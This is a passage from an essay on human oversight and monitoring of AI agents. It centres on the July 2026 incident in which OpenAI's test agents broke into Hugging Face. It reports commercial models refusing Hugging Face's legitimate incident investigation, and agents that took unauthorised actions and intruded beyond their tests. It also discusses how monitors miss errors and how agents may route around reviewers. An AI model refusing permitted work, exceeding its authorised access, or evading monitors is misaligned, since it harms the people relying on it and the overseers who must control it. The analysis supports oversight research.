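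The runs also failed 71% of the time, far more often than they would in a working office. Suppose only 10 runs in 1,000 were heading for failure, and the supervisor wrongly intervened in 3 of every 25 good ones, as two of these models did. It would then interrupt about 119 good runs to reach the 10 bad ones. In the simulation, needless interventions did almost no harm because the worker still completed the task. But a person who received all 129 interventions as alerts would soon expect each one to be false.

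### Whether overseers keep their skills

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that agents erode the abilities people need to oversee them. This extends Bainbridge's argument about automated plants to office work and programming. The employee checking deletions learned that fathers and sons can share an address when he handled such accounts himself. A colleague who has only approved an agent's work may not know this.

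An agent that writes software keeps changing what its overseer has to understand, a difficulty that Bainbridge's operators did not have. They could fall out of practice, but the process they supervised was still the one they used to run by hand. Programmers form a mental model of a system as they write it, whereas those who supervise an agent have to build one by reading.

The rise in interruptions among Anthropic's experienced users is weak evidence against this. Their experience was with the agent, which is different from skill at programming, and the comparison covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Bainbridge described what happens to operators over years, so a study published the following February could hardly have detected it.

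Herrmann is more hopeful and treats intervention as a way to learn. For example, when an AI system warns a plant operator that a pump is about to fail, she can keep a spare ready and let the old pump run to see whether the prediction is right. She can also check whether the system would still have caught past failures at a less sensitive setting. Experiments like these would help an overseer stay competent, but only where a wrong guess does little harm.

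### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests were meant to measure how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report. The first date also appears in a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

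| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents doing things it had not authorised |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a security test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of an internal service. Staff take the service offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
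| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises a further alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and begins containment |

The intrusion began on 11 July, eight days before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI then took about a day to recognise the link and start containing the agents. If its staff had worked twice as fast after the alert, they would have saved about half a day, but the intrusion had ended a week earlier, and they could have prevented it only by acting before 11 July.

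Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion. Sensing and transmission worked, since the alert reached people who investigated it, but they decided that the test could continue. In another case, transmission failed inside the company, because the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

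These signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. A test of hacking skills produces activity that looks like hacking even when nothing is wrong, so each suspicious reading was only weak evidence of a fault. In the detection formula, *D* was small, which made the delay long. In its report, OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts its staff had rightly dismissed, but it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

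Hugging Face knew much sooner that something was wrong. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, states that the company had detected and responded to an intrusion by autonomous AI agents earlier that week. Hugging Face did not yet know which model the agents ran on. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. For several days, Hugging Face knew about the attack while OpenAI had the means to stop the agents. A better stop switch at OpenAI would not have solved this form of Wiener's problem, because the information and the means to act on it were in different organisations.

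A better off switch would still have helped. OpenAI began containment on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

### Reading 17,600 actions

Someone might suggest that a person should simply have read what the agents were doing. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's later investigation, which recovered about 17,600 actions. They ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, or just under 108 hours. At 30 seconds an action, reading them takes

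17,600 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 147 hours.

A person who started reading the actions when the first one occurred and never slept would finish about 39 hours after the last one. At eight hours a day, the reading would take more than 18 days.

An action arrived about every 22 seconds, so if each took 30 seconds to read, two people reading at all times could keep up on average. That would take six people in three shifts, and they would fall behind whenever the agents sped up. The 30-second estimate is optimistic, because much of the material was encrypted. The record also did not exist as a single log at the time; Hugging Face reconstructed it afterwards, partly from files on a machine the agents had used.

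Grouping similar actions first reduces the time needed to review them. Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would take 52 hours to review at 30 seconds each. An operator who only has to decide whether to stop the agents needs even less time, because one clear sign of an attack is enough. But a person or a program still has to find that sign among 17,600 actions, and companies increasingly use AI for this.

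### AI systems that watch for people

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that used a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise. Several signals together exposed the attack. The company then investigated by running AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of the usual days.

The investigation nearly stalled at the start because the commercial AI models Hugging Face first used blocked its requests. The requests contained real attack commands, which triggered the models' safety rules. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers. It now advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. An AI monitor, like a cooling valve, has to work in an emergency, and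 a safety rule that is sensible on ordinary days can stop it from working.

OpenAI has since extended its own AI monitoring, which examines models' actions and the reasoning they write down as they work. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

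According to OpenAI, this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, staff would have had over 24 hours to complete steps that now have a target of about one hour and to shut the tests down. But this is OpenAI's own reconstruction, made after it knew what to look for, and it resembles the simulation in which Uber's revised software avoided the Tempe collision. An earlier alert also does not guarantee an earlier stop, since on 27 June staff had an alert two weeks in advance and let the test continue.

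For that reason, the new rule about pausing may matter more than the new monitor. A test should now stop after an alert unless someone can show that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June someone had to find a reason to stop it. Staff who do not understand what they are seeing will therefore pause the agents, which Knight Capital's staff needed permission to do.

The rule will last only if false alarms are rare. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day. If the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff spend up to 5 hours a day investigating 10 false alarms. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, they spend up to 50 hours a day investigating 100, and someone will propose relaxing the rule.

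A reviewing system can reduce interruptions to the user by dealing with the agent directly. Cursor, which makes programming software, reports that its AI reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and sends the agent an explanation so that it can try something safer. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. This saves them a lot of attention, but the figures do not show how many dangerous actions the reviewer lets through. When an agent tries again and succeeds, it may have found a safer method, or only one that the reviewer fails to recognise as dangerous.

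The person now depends on the monitor as the signalman depended on his telltales, and has to know how far to trust it. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of its tasks and a monitor misses 10% of such mistakes. If their errors are independent, a harmful mistake goes undetected in one task in 1,000. If the monitor runs on a similar model and fails in the same situations, it might miss 60% of the agent's mistakes, which would leave six undetected in 1,000 tasks. Testing the agent and the monitor separately would not reveal this overlap. The monitor can also have incomplete information, because the reasoning an agent writes down does not always match what determines its actions.

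Sha addressed the problem of who supervises the supervisor by making the supervisor much simpler than the machine. His argument doesn't cover a language model that monitors another model's work, because the monitor is not simpler than the model it checks. The company can back up the monitor with simple devices, such as a spending cap or a network block, that work whatever either model outputs. It can also test the monitor by planting harmless violations and timing how long reports of them take to reach a person. OpenAI says it is adding automatic probes to check regularly that its controls work.

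### What laws and guidance ask for

Wiener thought an operator needs both the power to stop a machine and information that arrives in time. A legal right to stop the machine provides only the first.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and to override its output. The overseer must also be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

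The article covers information well but sets no standard for time. A maker could supply a clear display and a working stop button for a system that does harm within two seconds. A court might decide that nobody can effectively oversee such a system, but the article does not require designers to compare the time a person has to intervene with the time they need, as ONR's inspectors do. The article does not yet apply, because in July 2026 the European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Many ordinary uses of agents, including most programming, fall outside the high-risk category.

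China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 calls for circuit breakers and one-click control, both means of stopping highly autonomous systems. One-click control needs an informed operator, whereas a circuit breaker that trips by itself does not. The framework also calls for steady improvement in how well people can explain and predict AI systems, but this general aim does not give operators a warning at the moment they need one.

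Under Singapore's guidance on agents, organisations should define points at which an agent needs human approval, including before irreversible actions and when it behaves unusually. The agent waits at these points for as long as the decision takes. The organisation still has to make sure that the person approving an action can see what the action will do.

An international meeting of AI safety researchers in Singapore in May 2026 went further, producing a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Under its principles for managing agents, which have no legal force, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should be unable to interfere with the controls. The principles also call for continuous monitoring and for explanations that an overseer can understand. The contributors accept that nobody can approve every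 action in a long task, so they would require human decisions where the risk is high or the result is hard to undo. These principles come closest to meeting Wiener's conditions, because reversal gives operators more time and monitoring gives them information, but each organisation still has to work out how many minutes its operators have.

Before 11 July, a rule requiring only a kill switch would have changed little, because OpenAI could have halted its tests but saw no need to. OpenAI's own targets are 30 minutes to notify someone and 30 more to rule out a false alarm. These are more useful than such a rule because an outsider could check whether the company meets them, but they are voluntary and OpenAI can lengthen them at any time.
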